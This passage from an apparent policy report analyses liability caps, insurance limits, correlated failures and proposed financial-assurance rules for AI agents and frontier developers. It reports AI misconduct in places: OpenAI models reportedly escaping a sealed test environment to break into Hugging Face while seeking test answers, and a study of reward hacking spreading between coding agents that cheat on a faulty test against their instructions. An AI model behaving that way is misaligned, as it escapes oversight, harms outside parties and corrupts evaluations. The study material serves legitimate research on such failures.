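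Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the outage. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because large companies had high deductibles and low limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Many policies pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted a set number of hours, so they paid nothing to customers who recovered quickly.

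Delta Air Lines had one of the largest losses. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which affected 1.3 million passengers, and estimated its cost at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability to Delta in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of what Delta claimed. CrowdStrike's standard terms cap its liability at the fees for the product in question over the subscription term.

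Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which might let it recover more than the contract allows. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.

There is a reasonable case for the cap. CrowdStrike pointed out that Delta took longer to recover than other airlines and had turned down its offers of help. A supplier cannot control whether a customer keeps good backups, and the customer knows far better what an outage would cost. Shavell makes a similar argument that liability does less good when the victims are the firm's own customers. An airline can negotiate and pay for a higher cap, or buy its own insurance.

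The argument does not apply to the passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike and no say in the cap. The new European directive would not help most of them, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as a missed holiday.

### How a fee-based cap grows

A cap based on fees rises with a supplier's sales, so it looks like an exposure-based rule. It works as one only while the possible loss per dollar of fees stays the same. Suppose a developer's contracts cap its liability to each customer at one year's fees, and a flaw then hits all its customers at once:

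| Situation | Customers | Yearly fee each | All caps together | Loss each | Share of losses the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million | $100,000 | 100% |
| Twice as many customers | 2,000 | $100,000 | $200 million | $100,000 | 100% |
| Agents handle ten times as much money | 2,000 | $100,000 | $200 million | $1 million | 10% |
| The developer then halves its price | 2,000 | $50,000 | $100 million | $1 million | 5% |

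In the second row the cap works well, because twice as many customers bring in twice the fees and suffer twice the losses. In the third row customers give their agents access to larger accounts, so losses grow tenfold while fees stay the same. The price cut then halves the developer's liability without making anything safer. Competition on price could therefore shrink the caps even as customers trust their agents with more money.

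The totals in the table are also high estimates of what the developer would owe, because customers cannot share their caps. If one customer pays $100,000 and loses nothing, its unused cap does not help another that pays the same and loses $50 million. Losses in a real outage are very uneven, so the developer would owe much less than the sum of its caps.

Even so, a fee-based cap is better than Germany's flat one when the number of copies grows. A cap based on the worst case, like the guarantee for offshore wells, would match the possible harm more closely than either.

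### One occurrence or a million?

Before applying a policy's limits, an insurer must decide whether the harm from one flaw is one occurrence or many. Many American courts look for the cause of the losses, which favours a single occurrence when all of them come from one flaw. But losses from a flawed AI model have several possible causes. The developer may have trained the model on bad data, skipped a test or released an update too early, and each agent's own harmful action could also be treated as a cause.

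Policies try to settle this with clauses that group claims:

- General liability policies commonly treat repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions as one occurrence. Insurers wrote this with things like pollution in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a million separate actions by software.
- Batch clauses in product policies treat all injuries from one defective batch as one occurrence. They would suit AI fairly well if the policy defined a batch as one version of a model.
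- Related-claims clauses, which are common in professional and cyber policies, group all claims that share a cause or a set of facts. They are the broadest, and an insurer might use one to group two different flaws by arguing that poor testing caused both.

A related-claims clause often assigns all related claims to the policy year of the first one. If a flaw produces claims in 2027 and 2028, all of them may fall under the 2027 policy, and the cover the firm bought for 2028 would pay nothing towards them.

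Courts have reached different answers when the wording was unclear. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers disputed whether two planes hitting two towers made one occurrence or two. The limit was about $3.5 billion per occurrence. In 2004, juries found one occurrence for the insurers that had used a form that defined the term broadly, and two for nine insurers whose wording left it undefined.

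A British case had the opposite result, and the policyholder recovered nothing. The bank TSB had to pay more than £125 million to compensate about 22,000 customers for bad pension advice. No single claim exceeded £35,000, and the policy had a deductible of £1 million per claim. TSB argued that all the claims came from one failure to train its staff. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that each piece of bad advice was a separate act, so no claim reached the deductible.

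An AI developer could end up in TSB's position. A flaw in its model is like poor training, the common cause of every mistake, while each agent's action is like one adviser's bad advice. Whether the losses are counted together or separately might depend on the legal basis of the claim. In a product liability case, the developer is liable because the model has a defect, which all the copies share, but in a negligence case about individual transactions, a court might count each transaction separately.

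Suppose a developer has a policy with a limit of $10 million per occurrence, an aggregate limit of $20 million and a deductible of $10,000 for each claim the policy counts separately. One flaw makes its agents lose $500 for each of a million people, or $500 million in total. These people are customers of 20 companies, 50,000 at each.

| The policy counts | Occurrences | Loss per occurrence | The insurer pays |
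|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | 1 | $500 million | $10 million |
| Each company | 20 | $25 million | $20 million |
| Each person | 1,000,000 | $500 | $0 |

If the flaw is one occurrence, the insurer subtracts the $10,000 deductible once and pays up to the per-occurrence limit. If each company's loss is a separate occurrence, the first two companies use up the aggregate limit. If each person's loss is a separate occurrence, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. A court could realistically count by company. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court grouped the claims of 214 investors in two holiday resorts by resort, rather than treating them as one claim or as 214.

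The size of each loss matters as much as the counting rule. If the same $500 million falls on 1,000 businesses that lose $500,000 each, the insurer pays $20 million instead of nothing when each business is counted separately. A small change in each loss near the deductible can also greatly change the payout. With a million victims counted separately, the insurer pays nothing if each person loses $10,000, but the full $20 million if each loses $10,020.

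Neither side can therefore know in advance whether it will want losses counted as one occurrence or many. An insurer will argue for one occurrence if the losses are few and large, and for a million if there are a million small ones.

Grouping clauses also work only within one policy. When CrowdStrike's update failed, thousands of its customers could claim under their own policies, each with a separate limit, so an insurer could have to pay many limits for one cause. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and AI agents from different companies would create a similar risk if they ran on one model.

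A regulator that accepts a certificate for $20 million of cover needs to know how the policy counts occurrences. A rule for AI could require policies to treat all harm from one version of a model as a single occurrence, and set the per-occurrence limit according to the number of agents running that version. It could also keep deductibles from reducing what victims receive. Under the American rules for fuel tanks, the insurer pays the victim the covered amount without subtracting the deductible, then recovers the deductible from the tank's owner.

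## Insurance now sold for AI agents: low limits, exclusions and evidence that failures spread

A company that had to prove it could pay for harm done by its AI agents would probably try to buy insurance. In 2026 it could rely on an ordinary business policy that doesn't mention AI, or buy a policy written for AI with a limit of up to about $50 million. Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and the AI policies often don't cover failures of the underlying model, which all the agents share.

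### Cover that does not mention AI

Most insurance against harm from AI agents is unintentional. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lay in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI. If a company's agent gives a client bad advice, the company's professional liability policy may pay, even though the insurer didn't consider agents when setting the premium. Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells cover for AI agents and would gain if companies stopped relying on silent cover. But a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes much the same market (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026).

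Silent cover is not tied to the size of a deployment. A company can go from ten agents to ten thousand during a policy year while its premium and limit stay the same, and its insurer may not know. In a 2025 survey, members of the Lloyd's insurance market said that insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI.

Insurers have responded mainly with exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for general liability policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. Another, AIG, obtained the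 right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

CSIS reproduces a table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. Coverage is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. These counts overstate the gap for a company with several policies, since its product liability policy may cover an injury that its cyber policy excludes. Even so, a regulator that accepts a $20 million general liability certificate this year could find that the policy excludes agents after its next renewal.

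### Fifty million dollars at most

A few specialists sell policies written for AI. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer for errors such as false statements by a model, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re's policy pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AXA XL's policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than those now available.

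The first section's example, in which each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million loss, gives a rough idea of how far $50 million goes:

| Agents | $50 million policy, per agent | Needed per agent if failures are independent | Needed per agent if their correlation is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $358 | $2,689 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $181 | $2,677 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 | $126 | $2,676 |

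On those assumptions, the policy is large enough for about 350,000 independent agents, but only about 19,000 with the slight correlation. With a million agents, it would not even cover the company's expected annual loss of $100 million.

When agents share a fault, a policy's exclusions matter more than its limit. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model for now, because one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a $25 million policy with this exclusion, and a flaw in the model they all use costs each of them $2 million. A regulator who added up their insurance certificates would count $25 billion of cover, but the insurers would pay none of the $2 billion in losses.

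The exclusion is also hard to apply. When an agent invents a fact and acts on it, the cause may be the model, the company's instructions or the documents it gave the agent. Trout and colleagues suggest that the insurer's investigator might rerun the request on the model alone, but this works only if the company kept detailed logs. Without them, the insurer and the company could argue for years about who pays, and meanwhile the victim might get nothing.

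Trout and colleagues think large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. This seems optimistic, because cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and Trout and colleagues put its worldwide premiums at only about $16 billion a year.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI reportedly had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025. That is $3 a person for 100 million users, or 30 cents a person for a billion. Both amounts are far more than the roughly two cents of cover Coupang had for each person affected by its data breach. But if each victim were owed the $68 that Korean courts have usually awarded, $300 million would cover about 4.4 million people, less than half a percent of a billion users.

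Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement from its own funds. The settlement was $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside for claims, but that money comes from the parent, so a captive is a form of self-insurance unless it passes some of the risk to outside insurers.

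Developers also limit what they owe their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, a fee-based cap like the one CrowdStrike used. The large developers promise to defend customers against copyright and similar claims, but CSIS says this promise doesn't cover harms such as injury, defamation or fraud.

Contracts don't protect people who have no agreement with the AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. They were apparently looking for the test answers. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its report. The models took no customer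 data, yet the computing power alone was worth a third of OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

### What many agents have in common

Trout and colleagues list several ways in which one cause could produce losses at many companies. They also explain why the danger may be smaller than it looks:

| Shared cause | Example | What may limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models for over 80% of deployments | In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made a model too flattering, and withdrew it a week later | Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider |
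| Three companies supply about 60% of cloud computing | An outage across a whole region | Large cloud companies have a good record of recovering quickly |
| Many companies use the same application or tool | A flaw that could expose customer data through any Salesforce agent | Security researchers find most such flaws before attackers exploit them widely |
| All models have the same weakness | A malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent | Developers patch quickly, and researchers have only demonstrated such attacks so far |
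| A court expands liability | A ruling that companies owe damages for a new kind of error | Widely accepted safety standards make rulings easier to predict |
| Agents react to one another | In 2023 users posted Bing's "evil" replies online, and Bing then read the posts and became easier to provoke | No such episode has lasted long or caused a catastrophic loss |

Each provider also runs several kinds of model, which may not all have the same flaw. Trout and colleagues conclude that the risk of joint losses is low or manageable for now, but they expect it to grow quickly as companies give agents more important work.

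A backup is most useful in an outage, because the company can see that the first model has stopped working. But Trout and colleagues also note that agents often produce plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally. A company won't switch to its backup if it doesn't know anything is wrong. A second provider also doesn't help against a court ruling, which could increase what every developer owes on the same day, whichever model it uses.

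### Would the backup make the same mistake?

Several studies suggest that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models were more likely to do so when they came from the same company or when both were accurate. Companies that choose the two best models on the market may therefore get less protection from having a second model than they expect.

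In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events lead all forecasters to make errors, but this applies to human forecasters too.

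If two models are each wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.77, both will be wrong on about 8%, so the second model catches only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes.

These correlations can't be used directly in the formula for a fleet's required sum, because they describe models answering the same question, while a million agents mostly do different jobs at different times. A shared mistake, like Waymo's freeway fault, causes large joint losses only if many agents meet the situation that triggers it.

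### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, and one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

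In most of the experiments, agents could see what others had submitted before they submitted their own code:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

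The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated. An insurer that gives a discount for automatic review would therefore need to ask whether other agents can still see the rejected work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent always cheated, 64 always behaved honestly, and the other 191 were free to do either. When the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% (about 57 agents) cheated three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

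This is some evidence for Nagaraj and Lee's idea that agents pass on part of their peers' behaviour, an effect that a simple count of agents doesn't capture. If two companies each run 256 agents on the same model but only one lets its agents read each other's work, a single bad action is more likely to spread at that company.

The results varied widely with the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so no company's models can be relied on not to copy them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with no money at stake. The study shows that misconduct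 can spread quickly, but gives little idea of how often it would start or what it would cost.

Warnings from honest agents were an easy and fairly effective remedy. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and two did after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. An insurer could reasonably charge less to cover a system that passes such warnings on, much as nuclear insurers charge less for safer plants.

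### Do incidents rise in step with use?

If twice as much use causes twice as many incidents, a requirement based on use should rise in proportion. Trout and colleagues tried to test whether incidents rise this way, using public data from 2023 to 2025. Their index of incidents averages four series: incidents reported in the news, lawsuits, and enforcement figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, such as the number of banned accounts. Their index of use combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the volume of messages and text, and what businesses spend on access to models.

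Incidents rose about 3.8-fold over the two years and use rose about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and the rate fell in all but one of the repeats.

They acknowledge several weaknesses in the data. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend, and the data for 2023 are incomplete. News outlets may stop reporting failures as they become routine, and businesses have good reason to hide theirs. Developers find more misuse when they look harder for it, and their figures include harm they prevented. Most of the usage figures cover consumers, although businesses run many of the agents that could cause large losses.

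OpenAI's figures alone are less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025 its enforcement actions rose 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. On these figures, incidents rose almost as fast as use, though better detection may have hidden some of the improvement.

Even if the 80% fall is real, large fleets may still need as much money per agent as small ones. The rate may have fallen because models improved and people learned to use them better, which would have made small fleets safer too. A company that ran ten times as many copies of the same agent tomorrow should still expect about ten times as many incidents.

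The index also counts incidents rather than dollars. If the average incident became more than about five times as expensive between 2023 and 2025, losses rose faster than use. That is quite possible, since the incidents in CSIS's report range from an Air Canada chatbot's promise of a refund, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The index doesn't show whether incidents happen together, either.

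### Pricing each task from the agent's log

Xu and colleagues tested whether insurers could price cover more accurately if they considered the customer, the task and the log of what the agent did. They simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer, from people who only look up documents to companies that handle money. When the insurer charged one price for the product, its estimate of the expected loss from a task was wrong by $17,700 on average. When it considered all three factors, the average error fell to $569.

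A single price also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial companies by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then stopped buying insurance and the price rose for everyone left. A flat requirement could have a similar effect if a company whose agents draft letters had to buy the same cover as one whose agents trade shares.

The size of the improvement depends on how Xu and colleagues built the simulation. They gave each task a hidden probability of failure and used it to generate both the agent's log and the expected loss, so the risk could be estimated almost perfectly from the logs. The same kind of risk score did much worse on 5,000 real logs from coding agents. When a failed task was compared with a successful one, the failed task had the higher risk score 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

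Tests on synthetic data can show whether a pricing method works under its assumptions and how it compares with other methods under the same ones, but not whether real logs are as informative or real losses as large. An expert review left 295 of 300 risk labels on real logs unchanged, but nobody had claims data to check the dollar amounts against. The simulation also draws each task's risk separately, so it doesn't test the shared shock that Xu and colleagues analyse elsewhere in the paper.

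Their results on prevention are more useful. On 1,000 real coding logs, stopping 19% of tasks for a check reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, although the losses were again estimates. Accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only determines who pays. Xu and colleagues think such pricing can work only for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions. An insurer would have no comparable history for an agent that can do anything its user asks.

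### Revenue or use?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price AI risk nearly this precisely. Cyber insurers mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. The insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details, and brokers and customers pressed them to keep the checks light. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be even harder to price, because companies don't have to report most incidents and experts disagree about which safeguards work.

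Suppose two companies each have revenue of $100 million. One runs 100 agents and the other runs 100,000, and each agent causes $100 of expected losses a year. The fair premiums are $10,000 and $10 million, but an insurer that looked only at revenue would charge each company about $5 million. The first company would go without insurance, and the second would pay about half the fair premium and have little reason to run fewer agents.

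Trout and colleagues reply that insurers can measure use directly. Model providers already record how many requests a customer's agents make and which tools they use, and could share these records with insurers, much as a device in a van reports its distance and speed. Insurers could also pay experts to attack an agent to see how much damage it might do, and test it on ordinary tasks to see how often it fails. Unlike past claims, which may involve a model that nobody uses any more, these tests measure the current system.

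They also argue that careful cyber insurers did better than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the worst-performing quarter of cyber insurers paid out a far larger share of their premiums in claims than the best-performing quarter, and the gap widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. A German survey found that losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. Both findings could mean that insurers made their customers safer, or only that they chose safer customers.

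Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about what insurers will do if nobody pushes them, and Trout and colleagues about what is technically possible. Even Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, concede in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that good risk models for the most capable AI are still missing. The difference between what insurers will do and what they could do matters if cover becomes mandatory. Texas's oil bonds seem to have worked partly because sureties charged risky operators more. If AI insurers set premiums by revenue, mandatory cover would guarantee some money for victims but do much less to prevent accidents.

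An insurer that measured each customer's use would still not know how many of its customers depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same providers, cloud companies or tools. A regulator could start collecting this information by asking for it on every certificate of cover, along with the number of agents and the amount of money they can move.

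## Proposals to make frontier developers prove they can pay

A regulator can put questions on a certificate of cover only if the law requires companies to hold one. No country appears to require developers of general-purpose AI to carry cover that rises with the size of their deployment. American lawmakers have concentrated on who should be liable when an AI agent does harm, while scholars and insurance specialists have proposed ways to ensure the liable company can pay. Most of their schemes would adjust the price of cover as a deployment grows but do not specify how much cover should be added.

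### Bills that decide who is liable

In October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on existing liability law, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the White House AI task force told developers to remedy "any and all harm" from their models. But courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer of an agent or the business using it should pay. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main American hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own.

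Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend that law. Their bill would make a developer liable for hacking by its agents if it knew or should have known they could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. The penalties would be civil and criminal, and some would apply to the people who run the agents, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is stricter. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc says developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would also impose strict liability, but only for catastrophes. It treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a legal category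 for work such as blasting that is dangerous even when done carefully.

None of these bills appears to require a developer to show in advance that it could pay. Shavell showed that the judgment-proof problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence, so the omission matters more for the two strict-liability bills.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* lists provisions on developers' and deployers' liability, unfair limits on liability and the registration of foreign AI companies, but none on insurance. Some state bills would reduce liability. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers that met a private body's standards, and Illinois's SB 3444 also proposed a shield. Proof that a developer can pay would do little for victims where a shield applied, because they could not claim the money.

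In 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with a cap on what they could owe. The Commission left the insurance requirement out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, and later withdrew the proposal.

### Size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already sorts developers by size, though for audits rather than insurance. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties depend on revenue and spending over the previous three years:

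| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of its safety plan |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The Act counts a company's affiliates towards its size, so a developer could not escape by splitting itself into subsidiaries, and it tests each company's size every month. Both details would suit an insurance rule. But a developer must pass both thresholds in a row to count as "large". One that had spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would not, although a company with so little income could be among the least able to pay for an accident.

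Under the Act, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. If agents with a shared flaw stole $500 from each of three million people, the $1.5 billion total would exceed the threshold only if the thefts counted as a single incident. An insurance duty that used this definition would lead to the same argument that insurers have over whether many losses are one occurrence.

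### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess each developer's risk and set its premium based on the computing power used to train its models, the results of capability and safety tests, and the scope of its deployment. A developer whose systems were hard to assess would pay more.

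Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects to letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, because this gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that is too lenient, by contrast, has to pay the resulting claims. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous.

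Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to link its checks to insurance. The amendment might have to change more than Weil suggests, because the Act bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. A court might decide that an insurer with $1 billion at stake has such an interest in the developer.

Policies would last a year and cover the whole company rather than one model. Weil compares them to workers' compensation insurance, where an employer pays a premium based on its expected payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year, when its actual payroll is known. If an insurer charged $200 a year per agent, a developer that expected to run 100,000 agents would pay $20 million at the start. If it ran 400,000 on average, it would owe another $60 million at the end of the year.

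This corrects the premium but not the limit. If the policy pays up to $1 billion, the cover falls from $10,000 an agent to $2,500 as the fleet grows from 100,000 agents to 400,000. Workers' compensation mostly avoids this problem, because policies generally pay whatever benefits the law sets for each injured worker, with no overall limit. No insurer could promise that for AI agents, so the government would have to raise the minimum cover as the fleet grew. Weil says the minimum should vary with circumstances but gives no formula.

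A year-end settlement would also come too late for a developer that grew a hundredfold in March. Weil would have insurers reconsider a policy immediately after a significant change, such as a major new training run, the release of the model for anyone to download, or the appearance of untested abilities. Weil's examples don't include a jump in the number of copies, but it would be easy to add.

### A few developers and only catastrophes

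Insurance makes an industry safer only if insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Trout's 2025 article sets out when this is likely. Insurers can inspect policyholders, charge them by risk, leave them to pay part of each loss, and refuse claims if they broke the policy's terms. Trout expects these tools to help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers already press companies to make safe products, but nobody presses them to protect outsiders, and startup founders tend to be too optimistic about disasters.

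Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate that would apply to a few major developers and cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a specialised mutual insurer. They could not meet the requirement with a captive that insured only its parent. That ban would affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both reportedly explored captives. Trout considers a broad mandate with low limits worse.

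A single insurer for all the leading developers could see which models share data, tools or methods, so it could judge the risk of them failing together better than competing insurers that each covered one developer. But it would have very few customers to spread losses across. Trout's mandate would also leave out routine losses, so a company whose agents made a million small mistakes might have no compulsory cover for them. Those losses would be left to the ordinary market, where insurers are adding exclusions for AI.

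### Who pays above the policy limit

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. The industry pool seems to cover the wrong losses. Insurers can most easily average out recurring losses, while the government would quickly have to pay for a rare flaw that hit every agent. Nuclear law instead uses its industry layer for large accidents.

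Trout and colleagues would more closely follow the order of payment used for nuclear liability, in which private money covers losses first and the government pays the excess. They add that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. These scores would help insurers set prices, and no private evaluator could produce them.

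A free government guarantee can encourage growth. Suppose the state pays all damages above $10 billion, and a developer's expansion raises the damage from its worst possible accident from $10 billion to $100 billion. The developer pays nothing for the extra $90 billion of risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes to avoid this by having the government charge developers a fee that depends on their risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in surveys. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honesty by giving more credit to answers that are more common than the group predicted. The fees would help fund safety research, and developers' own contributions to a project would determine how much public money it received.

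The scoring method can make experts report their estimates honestly, but it can't make them well informed. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. If experts disagreed as much about a disaster the state could insure, a fee based on the higher estimate would be five times the fee based on the median.

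Political support is another difficulty. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares several ways to cover joint AI losses. It finds that a government backstop could pay the most but has the weakest political prospects for now, because no large joint loss has yet forced governments and insurers to act.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the rest when one of them causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer owes $500 billion and can pay only $200 billion. If its four rivals have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, they would split the remaining $300 billion by paying $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion.

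Under the formula, a firm that doubles its computing power while its rivals' stays the same will owe a larger share, but if all of them double theirs, the shares don't change. The formula therefore divides a bill among the firms but doesn't set how much money the industry should have ready. Friedman expects the firms to protect themselves, perhaps through a mutual insurer like those that large American law firms have set up. A rule would also need to make each firm prove every year that it could pay, as reactor owners must.

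With so few members, each has a strong reason to watch the others. In the nuclear example, a $10 million inspection programme saved the owner of one reactor only about $158,000 a year. If four AI firms instead had to split a $100 billion bill equally, and the same programme cut the yearly chance of that bill by 0.1 percentage points, each firm would save $25 million a year on average. Any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole programme alone. Friedman thinks the firms might also share safety tools and agree on common practices, and suggests an antitrust exemption to make this clearly legal.

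Critics worry that a firm will take more risks if its rivals pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. But he also considers having them help earlier, possibly with a loan, for instance when a firm is close to an important safety discovery and its collapse would put its technology in less careful hands. This exception looks easy to abuse, since almost any frontier developer could say that its research was too valuable to lose.

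### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Investors could also provide the money. A catastrophe bond pays them a high return, but they lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them, perhaps as a condition of a licence. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets from the start, so victims would not depend on a guarantor's finances. West Virginia ran that risk when one surety backed much of its coal industry.

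The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average and would charge enough to cover that loss plus a premium four to six times as large, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most half the smallest property loss that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic, though according to AI Frontiers the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

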